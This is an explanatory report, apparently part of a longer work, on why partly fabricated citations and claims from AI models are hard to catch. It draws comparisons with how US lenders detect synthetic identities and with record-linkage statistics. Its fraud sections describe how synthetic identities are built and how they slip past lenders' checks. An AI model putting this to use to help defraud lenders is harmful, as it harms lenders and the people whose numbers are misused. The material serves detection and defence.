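Readers may be misled even when they are told which parts are false. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, gave people coherent stories in which some statements were marked as false. Participants tended to remember the false statements as true, whether or not the researchers had distracted them.

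The evidence is weaker for the idea that a familiar name makes a claim more believable. People rate a statement as more true when they have seen it before, and McLennan (2023), in *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims*, tested whether familiarity with only part of a claim has the same effect. For example, someone might read that the Nile flows northwards and later judge whether the Nile is the longest river in Asia. In three experiments, people accepted fully repeated claims more often than new ones, but accepted partly familiar claims about as often as new ones.

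One theory of the repetition effect would explain this. If a claim feels true because its parts are linked in memory, having recently read about the Nile would not link the river with Asia. But McLennan created familiarity by showing people trivia shortly beforehand. A reviewer who has known an author's work for ten years may react differently, especially if the invented paper is on that author's usual subject, because the reviewer already links the name with the topic in memory.

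All of this evidence concerns people judging a text without looking anything up. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a US survey of 1,503 people, found that many reported checking AI output, for instance against other online sources. But people who say they check may not catch errors, and the survey doesn't show whether half-true answers survive checking more often than invented ones. One fairly good experiment and some indirect evidence support the claim that partial fabrications are harder for unaided readers to catch. For readers who look things up, the claim still rests on the plausible explanation about names, links and typing errors.

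### Automated checkers

Whether partly fabricated citations are harder to catch than completely fabricated ones depends largely on how the checker works. A program that only looks up titles will flag most complete inventions, but it can't catch a partial fabrication that has a real title. Ansari similarly argues that a simple search should expose the 66 total fabrications in the NeurIPS sample, but that catching the 27 partial ones requires comparing authors, title, venue and year.

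A program that compares every field of a citation could catch partial fabrications more easily than complete ones. If the citation borrows its title or identifier from a real paper, the program can check the other details against an authoritative record, and a mismatch can refute the citation. If everything is invented, the search returns nothing, which is weaker evidence of fabrication.

When a reference only partly matches a real paper, it is hard to tell whether it was fabricated or just careless. Goldman reports that GPTZero's tool flags such references. Some of the errors it found were as small as an author's initials expanded into the wrong first name, a mistake an honest author could also make. Flagging every error like this will catch more fabrications, but it will also lead to false accusations against many people who were merely careless.

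A few fabricated references in a long genuine list cause a similar problem. Sakai and colleagues' program flagged at least one citation in 2,950 papers, but only 295 of those papers contained a fabricated one. The share was 77% among the 77 papers with four or more flags and 5% among the 2,256 papers with a single flag. Scanning errors and imperfect title matching produce stray flags in honest papers, and a lone fabrication looks like one of these until someone checks it by hand.

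For longer passages, the closest comparison is *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which seven language models wrote misleading articles on 60 topics using seven methods. For each topic and method, each model wrote one article from scratch and rewrote one genuine article, for 5,880 articles in all. Most of the methods changed the genuine article freely, but two called for changing a single fact, so those two are relevant here. The table gives the results for one of them, PoisonedRAG.

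| Measure | Written from scratch | Genuine article with one fact changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims supported by evidence on the web | 9.5% | 82.7% |
| Names and other attributions that were real | 45.0% | 70.1% |
| Apparent credibility of sources (0–100) | 79.7 | 91.4 |
| Resemblance to real journalism (0–100) | 72.9 | 80.4 |
| Apparent cost of checking (0–100) | 52.3 | 38.8 |

The first two rows come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which split each article into claims and searched the web for evidence. The other three are ratings by GPT-5.2, which judged the articles on appearance using a scale the researchers had tuned to match human ratings. GPT-5.2 rated the altered articles as more credible but also easier to check. The second method, MisinfoQA, produced the same pattern in those ratings, but it is a weaker comparison because its from-scratch task included no instruction to write anything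 false, and about half of the resulting claims had support.

The cost rating probably reflects how hard the typical claim would be to look up. In an altered article, the typical claim is true and well documented, but that does little to help a checker find a false one. Suppose a checker picks claims at random and treats any unsupported claim as a warning. In an article written from scratch, checking one claim gives about a 90% chance of a warning. In an altered article, reaching the same chance takes about a dozen claims (1 − 0.827¹² ≈ 0.90). This estimate is rough because it assumes that claims are independent and every article is average, but it shows why spot checks work much better on complete fabrications.

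A checker that tests every claim doesn't have this disadvantage, as long as it judges each claim correctly. Huang and colleagues don't report how often their checking program correctly identified a whole article as misleading, so their results don't include a detection rate for partial or complete fabrications.

Neither kind of article fits its label exactly, either. Genuine articles had support for about 96% of their claims, around 14 percentage points more than the altered ones. Since the checking program was supposed to extract 10 to 20 claims from each article, that difference is roughly one to three claims, so the models may have changed more than the one fact. The articles written from scratch often named real institutions. One, about a decision by the US Federal Reserve, got the interest rate and all nine of its names and contacts right, but called the vote unanimous in one paragraph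 and 9–1 in another.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested detection of false details in otherwise genuine text by planting 90 mistakes in research papers. Its AI checker found 60% of them, with better results on formulas (67%) than on ordinary text (56%). When the checker examined 60 published papers, human researchers confirmed 83% of the mistakes it reported. The study included no wholly invented papers, so the checker's 40% miss rate can't be compared with one for complete fabrications. The claim that partial fabrications are harder for machines to catch is therefore well supported for citation checkers that look only at titles and for spot checks of long passages, but untested for programs that compare every detail.

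## How do lenders and credit bureaus detect synthetic identities?

US lenders already compare several details at once, because a synthetic identity can pass a check on each detail alone. Their methods rely on the Social Security number and the credit file.

A Social Security number is a nine-digit number that the US government issues to citizens and many other residents, often soon after birth. The government introduced the numbers to track earnings and benefits, but banks and public agencies now also use them to identify people. A credit file records what a person has borrowed and whether they paid it back. Companies called credit bureaus, such as TransUnion and Experian, keep these files and sell the information to lenders, who use it to decide whether to approve a loan.

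The first three digits of a Social Security number used to tell lenders where it was issued, and the rest followed a predictable order over time. Lenders lost both clues in 2011, when the Social Security Administration began assigning numbers at random, as the Federal Reserve explained in *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019).

### Why no victim complains

A thief who steals an identity applies for credit using a real person's name, birth date and Social Security number. The victim eventually notices unfamiliar charges and reports them. A synthetic identity might instead combine one person's real Social Security number with an invented name, so the bills go to someone who doesn't exist. The number often belongs to a child, an elderly person or a homeless person, who is unlikely to look at a credit file.

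Fraudsters often make a synthetic identity look like a good customer for months or years, then borrow as much as they can and disappear. Lenders call this a bust-out. Many lenders discover the fraud only when their debt collectors can't find anyone to collect from, and others never do and record the loss as an ordinary bad debt. Sometimes the only complaint comes from the fraudster, who reports the invented customer as a victim of identity theft so that the credit bureau will remove the debt from the file.

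Every detection method is hard to evaluate because of the lack of complaints about synthetic identities. A bank can count stolen identities fairly well from victims' reports, but it only knows about the synthetic ones that it caught or that left an unpaid debt with no real person to collect from.

### Matching the details to one another

The most direct test is to check an applicant's name, birth date and Social Security number together against the Social Security Administration's records. According to the agency's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*, a lender submits the three details, and the service returns "yes" if the combination matches and "no" if it doesn't. With a "no", it also returns which details failed to match. It adds a warning if the records show that the holder of the number has died.

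The table shows how four made-up applications would fare.

| Applicant | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A real person using their own details | Yes |
| An invented adult with a child's number | No: name and birth date don't match |
| A thief using another person's name, birth date and number | Yes |
| A woman using her married name, when the agency has only her birth name | No: name doesn't match |

The service catches the invented adult, whose details might each look fine alone, but it also passes the thief and rejects an honest applicant. The thief passes because the service checks whether the details belong together, not whether they belong to the applicant. The Social Security Administration's *User Agreement* warns lenders that a match "does not provide proof or confirmation of identity". It also forbids them to advertise that the service will eliminate synthetic identity fraud.

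In the Federal Reserve's *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2020), industry experts predicted that the service would push criminals back towards ordinary identity theft, using a victim's real details with the criminal's own phone number and address. Later figures fit that prediction. About one financial application in 16 involved identity theft, according to SentiLink's *Identity Theft Hit a Record 6.12% of Applications in Early 2026* (2026). SentiLink put the synthetic share at 0.58% for the second half of 2025, and that share fell during those six months. But SentiLink sells fraud detection, and identity theft may have grown for other reasons, such as data breaches. US data breaches rose by 47% in 2025, and 78% of them exposed full Social Security numbers, according to TransUnion's *H1 2026 Update* (2026).

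Lenders also need the written consent of the number's holder to use the service, but on a fraudulent application the fraudster signs, so the real holder doesn't find out. An older version of the service, introduced in 2008, required a signature on paper and usually took several days. The electronic version, introduced in 2020, can return a result while the applicant waits. At current fees, a lender that uses its full allowance pays about 51 cents per check on the smallest plan and 3 cents on the largest.

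Only financial institutions and companies working for them may use the service. Experts told the Federal Reserve that fraudsters might start targeting organisations that can't use it, such as phone companies and hospitals. In 2020 the service also covered only new accounts, so it couldn't find synthetic identities that a bank had already accepted as customers.

### A history that fits the person

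Lenders can also compare a person's credit history with the rest of the application. The Federal Reserve gives the example of a 40-year-old whose credit file is only six months old. A lender can notice this mismatch even if every detail on the application is true. Each detail is plausible alone, but the combination is suspicious because most Americans have borrowed money, or at least held a credit card, by 40.

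The same comparison works with other details. The Federal Reserve says a 50-year-old whose email address has been active for six months, and who has no active account more than five years old, should also raise suspicion. Lenders can also check where a person first appears, because real people usually leave other records before they borrow, such as a birth certificate or driving licence, whereas a synthetic identity tends to appear first in a credit application. LexisNexis, a data company, found that the number of identities first reported by a credit bureau rose steeply after 2011, while the total number of new identities in the US, from births and immigration, stayed roughly constant.

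A fraudster can weaken this test by waiting, because every month of normal payments makes the file look more ordinary. The existence of a credit file is also very weak evidence that a person is real, because applying for credit can create one.

TransUnion estimated that lenders write off less than 30% of the accounts that probably belong to synthetic identities. The Federal Reserve inferred that the rest were temporarily behaving like normal customers. This may be right, but some of these accounts may belong to real people whom TransUnion wrongly labelled as synthetic, and an account in good standing looks the same in both cases.

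### Details shared by several applicants

Link analysis compares applicants with one another. If several people give the same Social Security number, at least one of them has the wrong number, and a lender can see this without checking official records. A shared phone number, address or device is weaker evidence, since families and flatmates share these too. Lenders also look for unlikely groups, such as a dozen people who can all use one credit card but share neither a surname nor a city.

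The method relies on criminal groups reusing addresses and phones to save money when they run hundreds of identities that need to receive post and calls. Each application might look harmless on its own, but the shared details would make the group of applications look suspicious. A single fraudster with one identity and one phone leaves far fewer links to find.

Link analysis also works better with more data. A group that spreads its applications across 20 banks may look like 20 unrelated customers unless the banks compare records. One company that the Federal Reserve interviewed searches for links across hundreds of financial institutions. Many banks hesitate to share data, partly because of privacy law and partly to avoid helping competitors.

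A bank that records a bust-out as fraud can search for other accounts with the same number, name or address, but it has no particular reason to search if it records the loss as an ordinary bad debt. The debt also drops off the credit file after seven years, and the fraudster can then try the same identity again.

Link analysis can find applications that share a detail, but it can't identify which applicant is lying. If an invented adult and a real 19-year-old apply with the same Social Security number, it flags both, and the lender still needs the joint check or some other record to find out whose number it is.

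### Traces outside the credit system

Most adults leave records unrelated to borrowing, such as links to relatives, vehicle registrations, voter registrations or property records. A synthetic identity may have a convincing credit file but none of these, so TransUnion compared the public records of synthetic and legitimate identities. According to FF News' *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data*, between 30% and 50% of the synthetic identities had no known relatives and no vehicle registrations, and identities with these gaps were up to seven times as likely to be synthetic.

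At least half of the synthetic identities therefore don't have those gaps. TransUnion's head of fraud, Steve Yin, called such records "not a definitive solution" and recommended combining them with the identifying details in credit files.

TransUnion also reported that none of the synthetic identities had an open bankruptcy, and called this a universal trait. This trait is nearly useless for detection because hardly any real people have an open bankruptcy either. A trait helps only if it is much more common among synthetic identities than among real ones.

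These records can expose forged documents, because a forged licence doesn't add an entry to the licensing agency's database. TransUnion warns that generative AI makes realistic forgeries easier to produce. The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, has recommended checking people against both Social Security and state motor-vehicle records. Meeting applicants in person is of limited help. ID Analytics, a company that sells fraud detection, found that only about half of synthetic identities came in through digital channels.

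### How much fraud do lenders miss?

ID Analytics also estimated that older fraud models miss 85% to 95% of likely synthetic identities. Its 2019 study counted how many of the applicants it had identified as potentially synthetic had been flagged by the older models. Those models look for signs of ordinary identity theft, such as a rush to spend before the victim notices, so they plausibly miss most synthetic identities. But the study measures how often the older models' results differed from ID Analytics' own. If some of those applicants were real people, the older models were right not to flag them.

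A credit union told the Federal Reserve that its own machine-learning tool flagged about 85% of applications from synthetic identities in early tests. The Federal Reserve doesn't report how the credit union knew which applications were synthetic, or how many genuine applicants the tool flagged.

TransUnion is the usual source for the amount of money at risk. Its *H1 2025 Update* (2025) put US lenders' exposure to synthetic identities at a record $3.3 billion at the end of 2024. The company's 2026 report gives $3.1 billion for the same date and $2.6 billion for the end of 2025. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Synthetic identities leave US lenders with $2.4 billion in fraud exposure* that the figure was $2.4 billion at the end of June 2026, including $1.5 billion in car loans.

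Exposure here means the credit that synthetic identities could use, so it measures potential losses. It covers only car loans, two kinds of credit card and unsecured personal loans. TransUnion calculates it with a proprietary formula, according to Banking Exchange's *Lenders Increasingly Targeted by Fake Identity Scams*. The consultancy Auriemma produced an older and larger estimate, that synthetic identities cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016. That figure estimates actual losses, so comparing the two wouldn't show whether the problem has shrunk.

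The recent fall in TransUnion's estimate is hard to interpret. Lenders may be stopping more synthetic identities at the application stage. TransUnion suggests that fraudsters may be moving to less prepared industries, such as education and healthcare. Or the newest synthetic identities may be harder for TransUnion to detect, in which case the estimate would fall while the fraud continued.

Independent evaluations could help settle this, but they are hard to find, and almost all published figures come from companies that sell detection tools. This may be partly because the Social Security Administration's agreement for the joint check bars lenders from publishing any analysis or research about the results they receive. Older figures are also difficult to compare because lenders had no standard definition of synthetic identity fraud until the Federal Reserve published a recommended one in 2021.

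### Honest people who look synthetic

Every sign of a synthetic identity also occurs among real people. A young adult has a short credit file, as does a 40-year-old who immigrated last year, and someone who was poor for most of their life or has just left prison may have one too. The Federal Reserve warns that judging such applicants only by the length of their credit history could unfairly deny them credit. Lenders can help young adults by comparing the file with the applicant's age instead of setting one minimum length for everybody, but this doesn't help the 40-year-old immigrant.

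Public records cause similar trouble, because many students own neither a car nor a home, and immigrants who aren't citizens generally can't register to vote. Names also cause mismatches, such as when a customer is Robert in one database and Bob in another. The Federal Reserve's experts noted that consumers can find such errors difficult to correct.

Some signals also become less useful over time. The Federal Reserve lists a Social Security number issued after 2011 as a common characteristic of synthetic identities. At present, an adult with such a number is usually either a fairly recent immigrant or an impostor. From about 2029, Americans who received such numbers at birth will start to turn 18 and apply for credit, and millions of them will match the signal.

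A single signal can perform badly because synthetic applications are rare. Suppose that 0.58% of applications are synthetic, as SentiLink found, and that having no known relatives and no registered vehicle multiplies the odds by seven, the top of TransUnion's range. Only about 4% of applicants with this trait would be synthetic, so a lender that rejected them all would turn away roughly 24 real people for every synthetic one. This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different companies and populations, but no plausible adjustment would make the signal reliable alone.

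The Federal Reserve therefore advises lenders to combine several signals. If three independent signals each multiplied the odds by seven, about 67% of the applicants who showed all three would be synthetic. (Record linkage treats agreement between records in a similar way, through match weights.)

The signals aren't independent, and combining them helps most when honest people trigger them for different reasons. A recent immigrant may have a short file, no property, no voter registration and no relatives on record, all because of one move. A model that counts these as four separate warnings will wrongly rate the identity as very likely synthetic. A fifth signal of the same kind would make the error worse, but a match with Social Security Administration records could remove much of the doubt, because it doesn't depend on how long someone has lived in the country.

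Lenders have a strong incentive to accept some false alarms. Coalesce, an AI company, estimated that the average loss from a synthetic identity was 4.6 times a typical credit loss, although its data came from smaller institutions. A lender avoids that loss when it catches a synthetic identity, while a false alarm mostly harms the person refused a loan.

That person may also struggle to find out what went wrong, because lenders are not allowed to tell applicants which detail failed the Social Security check. The rule presumably stops fraudsters from correcting their applications, but it also keeps an honest applicant from learning that the agency has an old surname on file. McConvey (2026) reported in *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores* that TransUnion launched a score for synthetic identity risk in October 2026. The score is supposed to help lenders explain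 refusals under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on credit reports. If it comes with reasons, a real person could at least dispute them.

### What carries over to AI answers

A citation, like a loan application, consists of details that should all point to the same record. Most of the lenders' methods have some counterpart in checking citations.

| Check on an applicant | Counterpart for a citation | Main weakness |
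| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, birth date and number match one official record | Title, authors, year and DOI match one index entry | No index covers every publication |
| The credit file is as old as the applicant's age suggests | A supposedly famous old paper has been cited by others | Genuine papers can be obscure |
| Two people don't share one number | Two papers don't share one DOI | Many citations have no DOI |
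| The person appears in records outside credit | The paper appears on its author's own publication list | Such lists are often incomplete |

The joint check applies best to AI citations. Software can compare a citation's fields with an index entry and, like the Social Security service, report which ones don't match. But just as a thief with a full set of real details passes the identity check, a real paper cited for a finding it doesn't contain passes the citation check. Catching that error requires a support check.

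A claim's history and the traces it has left elsewhere are useful supporting evidence. If an answer describes a landmark experiment from 1985 that nobody seems to have mentioned since, a reader should be suspicious, just as a lender would be of a 40-year-old with a six-month credit file. But a new preprint or a paper in a small regional journal also has few traces, because it is new or little known, like a recent immigrant with a short credit history. A checker who relies on traces will wrongly accuse people who cite such papers of fabrication.

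Link analysis is only partly useful for detecting fabricated references. A DOI attached to two different titles is as suspicious as a Social Security number with two names, and checking for this would expose the hijacked identifiers in the NeurIPS sample. Other kinds of sharing are less informative, because fraudsters reuse addresses when new ones cost money, but a model can easily invent a new journal article. Authors also copy references from one another's papers, so a fabricated reference can look genuine because it appears repeatedly.

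Lenders also get feedback that citation checkers don't. When a synthetic customer stops paying and collectors find nobody, the bank gets evidence about its earlier decision, though it sometimes draws the wrong conclusion. A fabricated citation can sit unnoticed in a reference list for decades. Fraudsters, however, change their methods when lenders add a check. A model that fills in page numbers from memory isn't adapting to a particular checker, so a check that works on its citations may keep working for longer.

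The largest gap is the lack of a single authoritative register. The Social Security Administration issues the numbers itself, so a number missing from its records is false. The organisations that register DOIs can likewise confirm whether a DOI exists, but many genuine books, reports and older articles never received one. Outside publishing, most claims have no identifier at all. If a search for the chemist's train journey at the age of nine finds nothing, the claim remains unresolved.

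## How does record linkage decide which details belong together?

A check that requires exact agreement, like the Social Security service that lenders use, rejects many genuine records because people change their names and clerks mistype them. Record linkage tolerates some mismatches. It uses statistics to weigh the details that agree against those that don't and decide whether two records describe the same person or thing.

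*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) traces the first computer program for record linkage to 1959. Howard Newcombe and colleagues wanted to connect 34,138 births in British Columbia with the parents' marriage records, but the two files shared no identifying number. In one pair of records, the husband was called Ayad in the marriage record and Ayot in the birth record, and the wife's first initial changed from M to B. But the wife's surname, the husband's initials and both spouses' provinces of birth agreed, which would be unlikely for two different couples.

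The program estimated how much more likely each pattern of agreement was if two records described the same couple than if they described different couples. It linked the records if this ratio was high enough. It found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

### Match weights

Ten years later, Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), turned Newcombe's method into a general theory, which is still the most widely used one. For each field, such as a surname or birth date, the model needs two probabilities:

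- *m* is the chance that the field agrees if the two records describe the same person.
- *u* is the chance that the field agrees if they describe different people.

Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, describes *m* as a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence. For example, birth dates might agree in 98% of true matches (*m*), with typing errors causing the rest to differ. Among people born within the same 30 years, two different people share a birth date in about 1 in 10,000 pairs (*u*).

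A field's match weight measures the evidence the field gives for or against a match. The weight is log₂(*m*/*u*) if the field agrees and log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)) if it disagrees. Each positive point doubles the odds that the records match, and each negative point halves them.

With the figures above, agreement on the birth date adds about 13 points and disagreement subtracts almost 6. Agreement on sex is much weaker evidence, because half of all unrelated pairs agree on it. If *m* is again 98%, agreement adds only 1 point, but disagreement still subtracts 4.6.

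The total also includes a starting weight for the prior odds, the odds of a match before anyone compares the fields. These odds are usually very low, since most pairs of records from two large files describe different people. A total of *M* points means odds of 2 to the power *M*.

In Splink's example, the starting weight is −6.67. The forename adds 4.74 points, the surname 6.49 and the email address 8.00, while the birth date subtracts 1.97 and the city 1.12. The total is about 9.5 points, or a 99.9% chance that the two records describe one person, even though two of the five fields count against a match.

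Fellegi and Sunter then set two thresholds. The program links pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. They expected human review to be expensive, and they proved that this rule leaves the fewest pairs to review for any chosen rates of false links and missed links.

The proof assumes that *m* and *u* are correct, and it doesn't establish which error rates to choose. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) points out that in practice this choice is subjective and people often base it on reviewing pairs by hand.

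### Estimating the probabilities

Estimating *u* is fairly easy, because almost all possible pairs are non-matches. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of two files with 1,000 records each. The files form a million possible pairs, of which at most 1,000 can be true matches if neither file contains duplicates. So the share of all pairs that agree on a field is a good estimate of *u*.

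Estimating *m* requires some pairs that are known to match. Sayers and colleagues describe a study that treated two hospital records as belonging to the same patient if their hospital number or NHS number agreed, and then counted how often the other fields differed. If the year of birth differs in 5% of such pairs, *m* for that field is 0.95. For citations, a DOI could identify matching pairs in the same way.

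Both probabilities can also be estimated without any known matches. With three independent fields, there are seven unknowns (three values of *m*, three of *u* and the number of true matches). Fellegi and Sunter showed how to find them from seven counts of how often the fields agree. Newer programs mostly use expectation-maximisation, which starts from a guess at *m* and *u* and uses it to calculate how likely each pair is to match. It then re-estimates *m* and *u* from those likelihoods, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

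A single *u* for each field doesn't reflect that some values are much more common than others. Fellegi and Sunter give the general rule as "the rarer the name the larger the weight". In an example from Sayers and colleagues, two files each list the same ten people, seven called Smith and three called Sayers. Agreement on "Smith" less than doubles the odds of a match, but agreement on "Sayers" multiplies them by about five.

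The rule matters for citations because many researchers share a name. Binette and Steorts mention that MEDLINE, a medical index, once held 15.3 million publications, of which 15,980 listed a "J. Lee" as an author. A citation to J. Lee would therefore match about one paper in a thousand by chance, while a very unusual name might identify a single researcher.

### Scoring a citation

Suppose a program compares a citation with an index of a million papers that includes the cited paper. The prior odds that any one record is the cited paper are then about one in a million. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

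| Field | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title | 0.95 | 0.00001 | +16.5 | −4.3 |
| First author | 0.97 | 0.005 | +7.6 | −5.1 |
| Year | 0.90 | 0.08 | +3.5 | −3.2 |
| Venue | 0.85 | 0.02 | +5.4 | −2.7 |

If all four fields agree, their weights sum to 33.0. Subtracting 19.9 for the prior odds leaves 13.1, or odds of about 8,800 to 1.

Counting gives the same result. The right record agrees on all four fields about 70% of the time (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.85). Among the million wrong records, an expected 0.00008 agree on all four by coincidence. Dividing 0.70 by 0.00008 gives about 8,800.

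The next table shows what happens when some fields disagree. It assumes the program links records with at least a 95% chance of a match, rejects those with less than a 5% chance and refers the rest to a person.

| Fields that disagree | Odds of a match | Chance of a match | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8,800 to 1 | 99.99% | Link |
| Year | 85 to 1 | 98.8% | Link |
| Venue | 32 to 1 | 96.9% | Link |
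| First author | 1.4 to 1 | 58% | Human review |
| Year and venue | 0.3 to 1 | 23% | Human review |
| Title | 1 to 216 | 0.5% | No link |

If the first author doesn't match, the odds that the record is the right one fall from 8,800:1 to about 1.4:1. The right record produces this pattern about 2.2% of the time, and the expected number of wrong records that produce it is 0.016. The citation is therefore almost as likely to refer to a different paper with the same title, year and venue as it is to contain a mistake.

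In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 cited the 2020 conference paper with the wrong year and venue. That citation fits the fifth row, so with these weights a person would have to review it.

### A slip or an invention

Statisticians designed record linkage to tolerate errors in genuine records. The score estimates which record a citation refers to, but it can't show whether a mismatched field is a person's mistake or a model's invention, because both have the same effect on the total. If only the year or the venue is invented, the program in this example links the citation automatically. That works for an index that counts citations, but a fabrication detector that did the same would miss the invented detail.

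Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited his work. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that Cabanac couldn't recognise the reference, whose title only resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. The matching software apparently tolerated the differences, treating a garbled citation as an imperfect copy of a real one and crediting it to Cabanac.

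Giving rare values extra weight can make this worse. Suppose a title is so distinctive that the chance of a coincidental match is one in 100 million instead of one in 100,000. A citation with that title and the wrong first author would then have odds of about 1,400 to 1 and would no longer go to human review. Those odds justify confidence about which paper the citation refers to, but distinctive, famous titles are also the ones a language model is most likely to reproduce correctly before inventing the other details.

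Estimating *m* from the data carries a similar risk. If a collection contains many model-written references with real titles and false authors, authors will often disagree even when the papers match. This lowers the estimate of *m* for authors, so a wrong author counts less against a match. If *m* for the first author fell from 0.97 to 0.70, a wrong author would leave odds of about 14 to 1 instead of 1.4 to 1.

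Telling a person's slip from a model's invention requires a different comparison, between how often people and models make this error. Suppose people get the first author wrong in 3% of references that are otherwise right, and models do so in 50%. A wrong first author then makes the odds that a model wrote the reference about 17 times as high. The base rate also matters. If models wrote 1% of these otherwise correct references, they would have written only about 14% of those with a wrong first author.

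### Fields that agree for the same reason

Adding the weights is only correct if the fields are independent. Fellegi and Sunter needed this assumption for both true matches and non-matches. An error in one field must not make an error in another more likely when the records truly match, and a coincidental agreement on one field must not make another more likely when they don't.

Addresses break the second rule. Sayers and colleagues point out that two records with the same postcode will probably have the same street and county too, so counting all three as separate evidence overstates how likely the records are to match. Splink's documentation similarly recommends choosing columns that aren't highly correlated.

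Genuine citations often break the first rule. Citing a paper's preprint instead of the journal version can change both the year and the venue. *A hierarchical Bayesian approach to record linkage and population size problems* makes the general point that when one cause produces several disagreements, the estimates of *m* and *u* "lose their meaning" (2010).

In the worked example, independence implies that the year and venue both disagree in 1.5% of true matches. If preprints raised that to 8%, the odds of a match for this pattern would rise from 0.3 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1. The independence assumption therefore makes the program underestimate the odds of a match when someone cites a preprint.

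Coincidental matches are the larger problem for text written by a language model. A value of *u* such as 0.02 for the venue comes from comparing unrelated papers, but a model generates a venue, an author and a year that suit the title. A real paper with a similar title is likely to share some of these details because they suit its title too.

Suppose a model invents a paper whose title is so close to a real one that the program counts the titles as agreeing. In such cases, the first author might also agree 20% of the time, the year 20% and the venue 40%. If these figures replace the usual *u* values, full agreement gives odds of about 4.4 to 1 that the two records describe the same paper. The program would instead calculate odds of 8,800 to 1, which is 2,000 times too high, and would link the invented paper to the real one without review.

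The prior odds have a related flaw, because they are based on the assumption that the cited paper is in the index. If the paper doesn't exist, every record is wrong, and the program only picks the one that happens to resemble the citation most.

Fellegi and Sunter knew that real data would violate the independence assumption, but they believed that linkage would be "quite robust against departures from independence" if the files contained enough identifying information. Binette and Steorts describe a 2019 study that partly supports them. In it, allowing for dependence between fields improved accuracy when the fields distinguished people poorly, but made little difference when they distinguished people well.

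This is encouraging for citations, because a title usually identifies a paper well. But the evidence comes from records of real people, and robustness there doesn't guarantee robustness against plausible text generated by a model.

Khvatov and Neyman (2026), in *CVPL*, generated artificial customer records that kept the correlations between the fields of an original dataset, then tried to link them back to the 10,000 original records. The Fellegi–Sunter method found a link for about 98% of the records, but its top-ranked match was essentially never correct. Something similar may happen with model-written citations, where the fields fit together because the model has learned which values go together.

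The result probably overstates the danger for citations. The customer records had fields such as region, age and gender, but nothing as distinctive as a title. The original data were also simulated, and Khvatov and Neyman used the older method as a baseline for their own. Their method linked about 18% of the same generated records, and its top match was right only 0.5% of the time.

### Matching citations in practice

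Crossref, a non-profit that registers DOIs for publishers, matches references to papers on a very large scale. Its matchers also score how well a reference fits each record and accept the best-scoring record if its score is above a threshold, but they don't calculate *m* and *u*.

In 2018 Crossref tested its existing method, which split each reference into fields and compared them one by one, against methods that give the whole reference to a search engine. The best search-based method adds a validation step. Crossref's *Matchmaker, matchmaker, make me a match* explains that this step looks for each candidate's year, volume, issue, pages and first author's surname in the reference, and combines what it finds with the search score.

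Crossref's *Reference matching for real this time* reports a test on 2,000 references that publishers submitted as plain text. Staff worked out the right answer for each, partly by searching manually.

| Method | Precision (share of links that were right) | Recall (share of true links found) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field by field | 98.95% | 86.85% |
| Search, fixed threshold | 86.86% | 81.91% |
| Search, threshold adjusted for length | 77.12% | 91.21% |
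| Search with validation | 98.09% | 94.56% |

Without validation, up to 23% of the links were wrong. Checking years, volumes and authors reduced this to about 2% and also found more of the true links. This is good evidence for comparing several details together instead of trusting a search engine's first result. When publishers had already split the references into fields, the advantage over the older method nearly vanished. Crossref's *What if I told you that bibliographic references can be structured* gives the two methods combined precision and recall scores of 96.6% and 95.9%.

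The test is much less informative about fabrication. Of the 806 plain-text references that should have matched nothing, the best method linked 15, or 1.9%, to a paper. These references date from before ChatGPT, so most presumably cited genuine works that Crossref had no record of. A model-written reference that imitates a real paper would be harder to reject. The test also counted a link as correct if it led to the right paper, even if the reference had the wrong year or a missing author.

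A reference's details can match the wrong article even when nothing is fabricated, as a later failure shows. Many online-only journals number their articles instead of their pages. Kriváchy (2025), in *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals*, found that the publisher's data service left out the article number in most formats and gave every article a starting page of 1. A reference built from these data therefore matched Article 1 of the volume on journal, volume and "page", whichever article its author meant to cite.

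Citations were credited to the wrong papers. In both *Scientific Reports* and *Nature Communications*, five of the ten most cited articles were numbered 1. After Kriváchy's preprint appeared, Crossref found about 150,000 wrong links among its nearly 2 billion and traced about three-quarters of them to its own matching process. Crossref changed the process in January 2026 to prevent new errors of this kind but had not yet corrected the old ones, according to its article *Improving our reference matching strategy to reduce incorrect citation links*.

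In Fellegi–Sunter terms, *u* for the starting page was close to 1 in these journals because every article started on the same page number, so agreement on the page should have added nothing to the score.

### Making the score more useful

One remedy is to model the dependence between fields. Daggy, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage*, looked for duplicate patients in a county health registry with 779,466 records. They first fitted the standard model and calculated how correlated each pair of fields should be if the independence assumption held. Telephone number and ZIP code were much more correlated than the model predicted, so the researchers added a term for that pair. Declared matches fell from 1,152 to 1,082.

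The 70 pairs that dropped out were probably false matches, but Daggy and colleagues didn't check them by hand. Using the same method to catch invented citations would be harder. It would require estimates of how often a model's invented author, year and venue agree with those of a similar real paper, and these frequencies probably vary between models and topics.

Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, estimate how many links are false by adding artificial records, or decoys, to one of the files. Decoys can't have a true match, so any link to one is false. Suppose someone adds 1,000 decoys to a file of 10,000 real records, and the program makes 5 links to decoys and 500 to real records. There are ten times as many real records as decoys, so about 50 of the 500 links are probably false.

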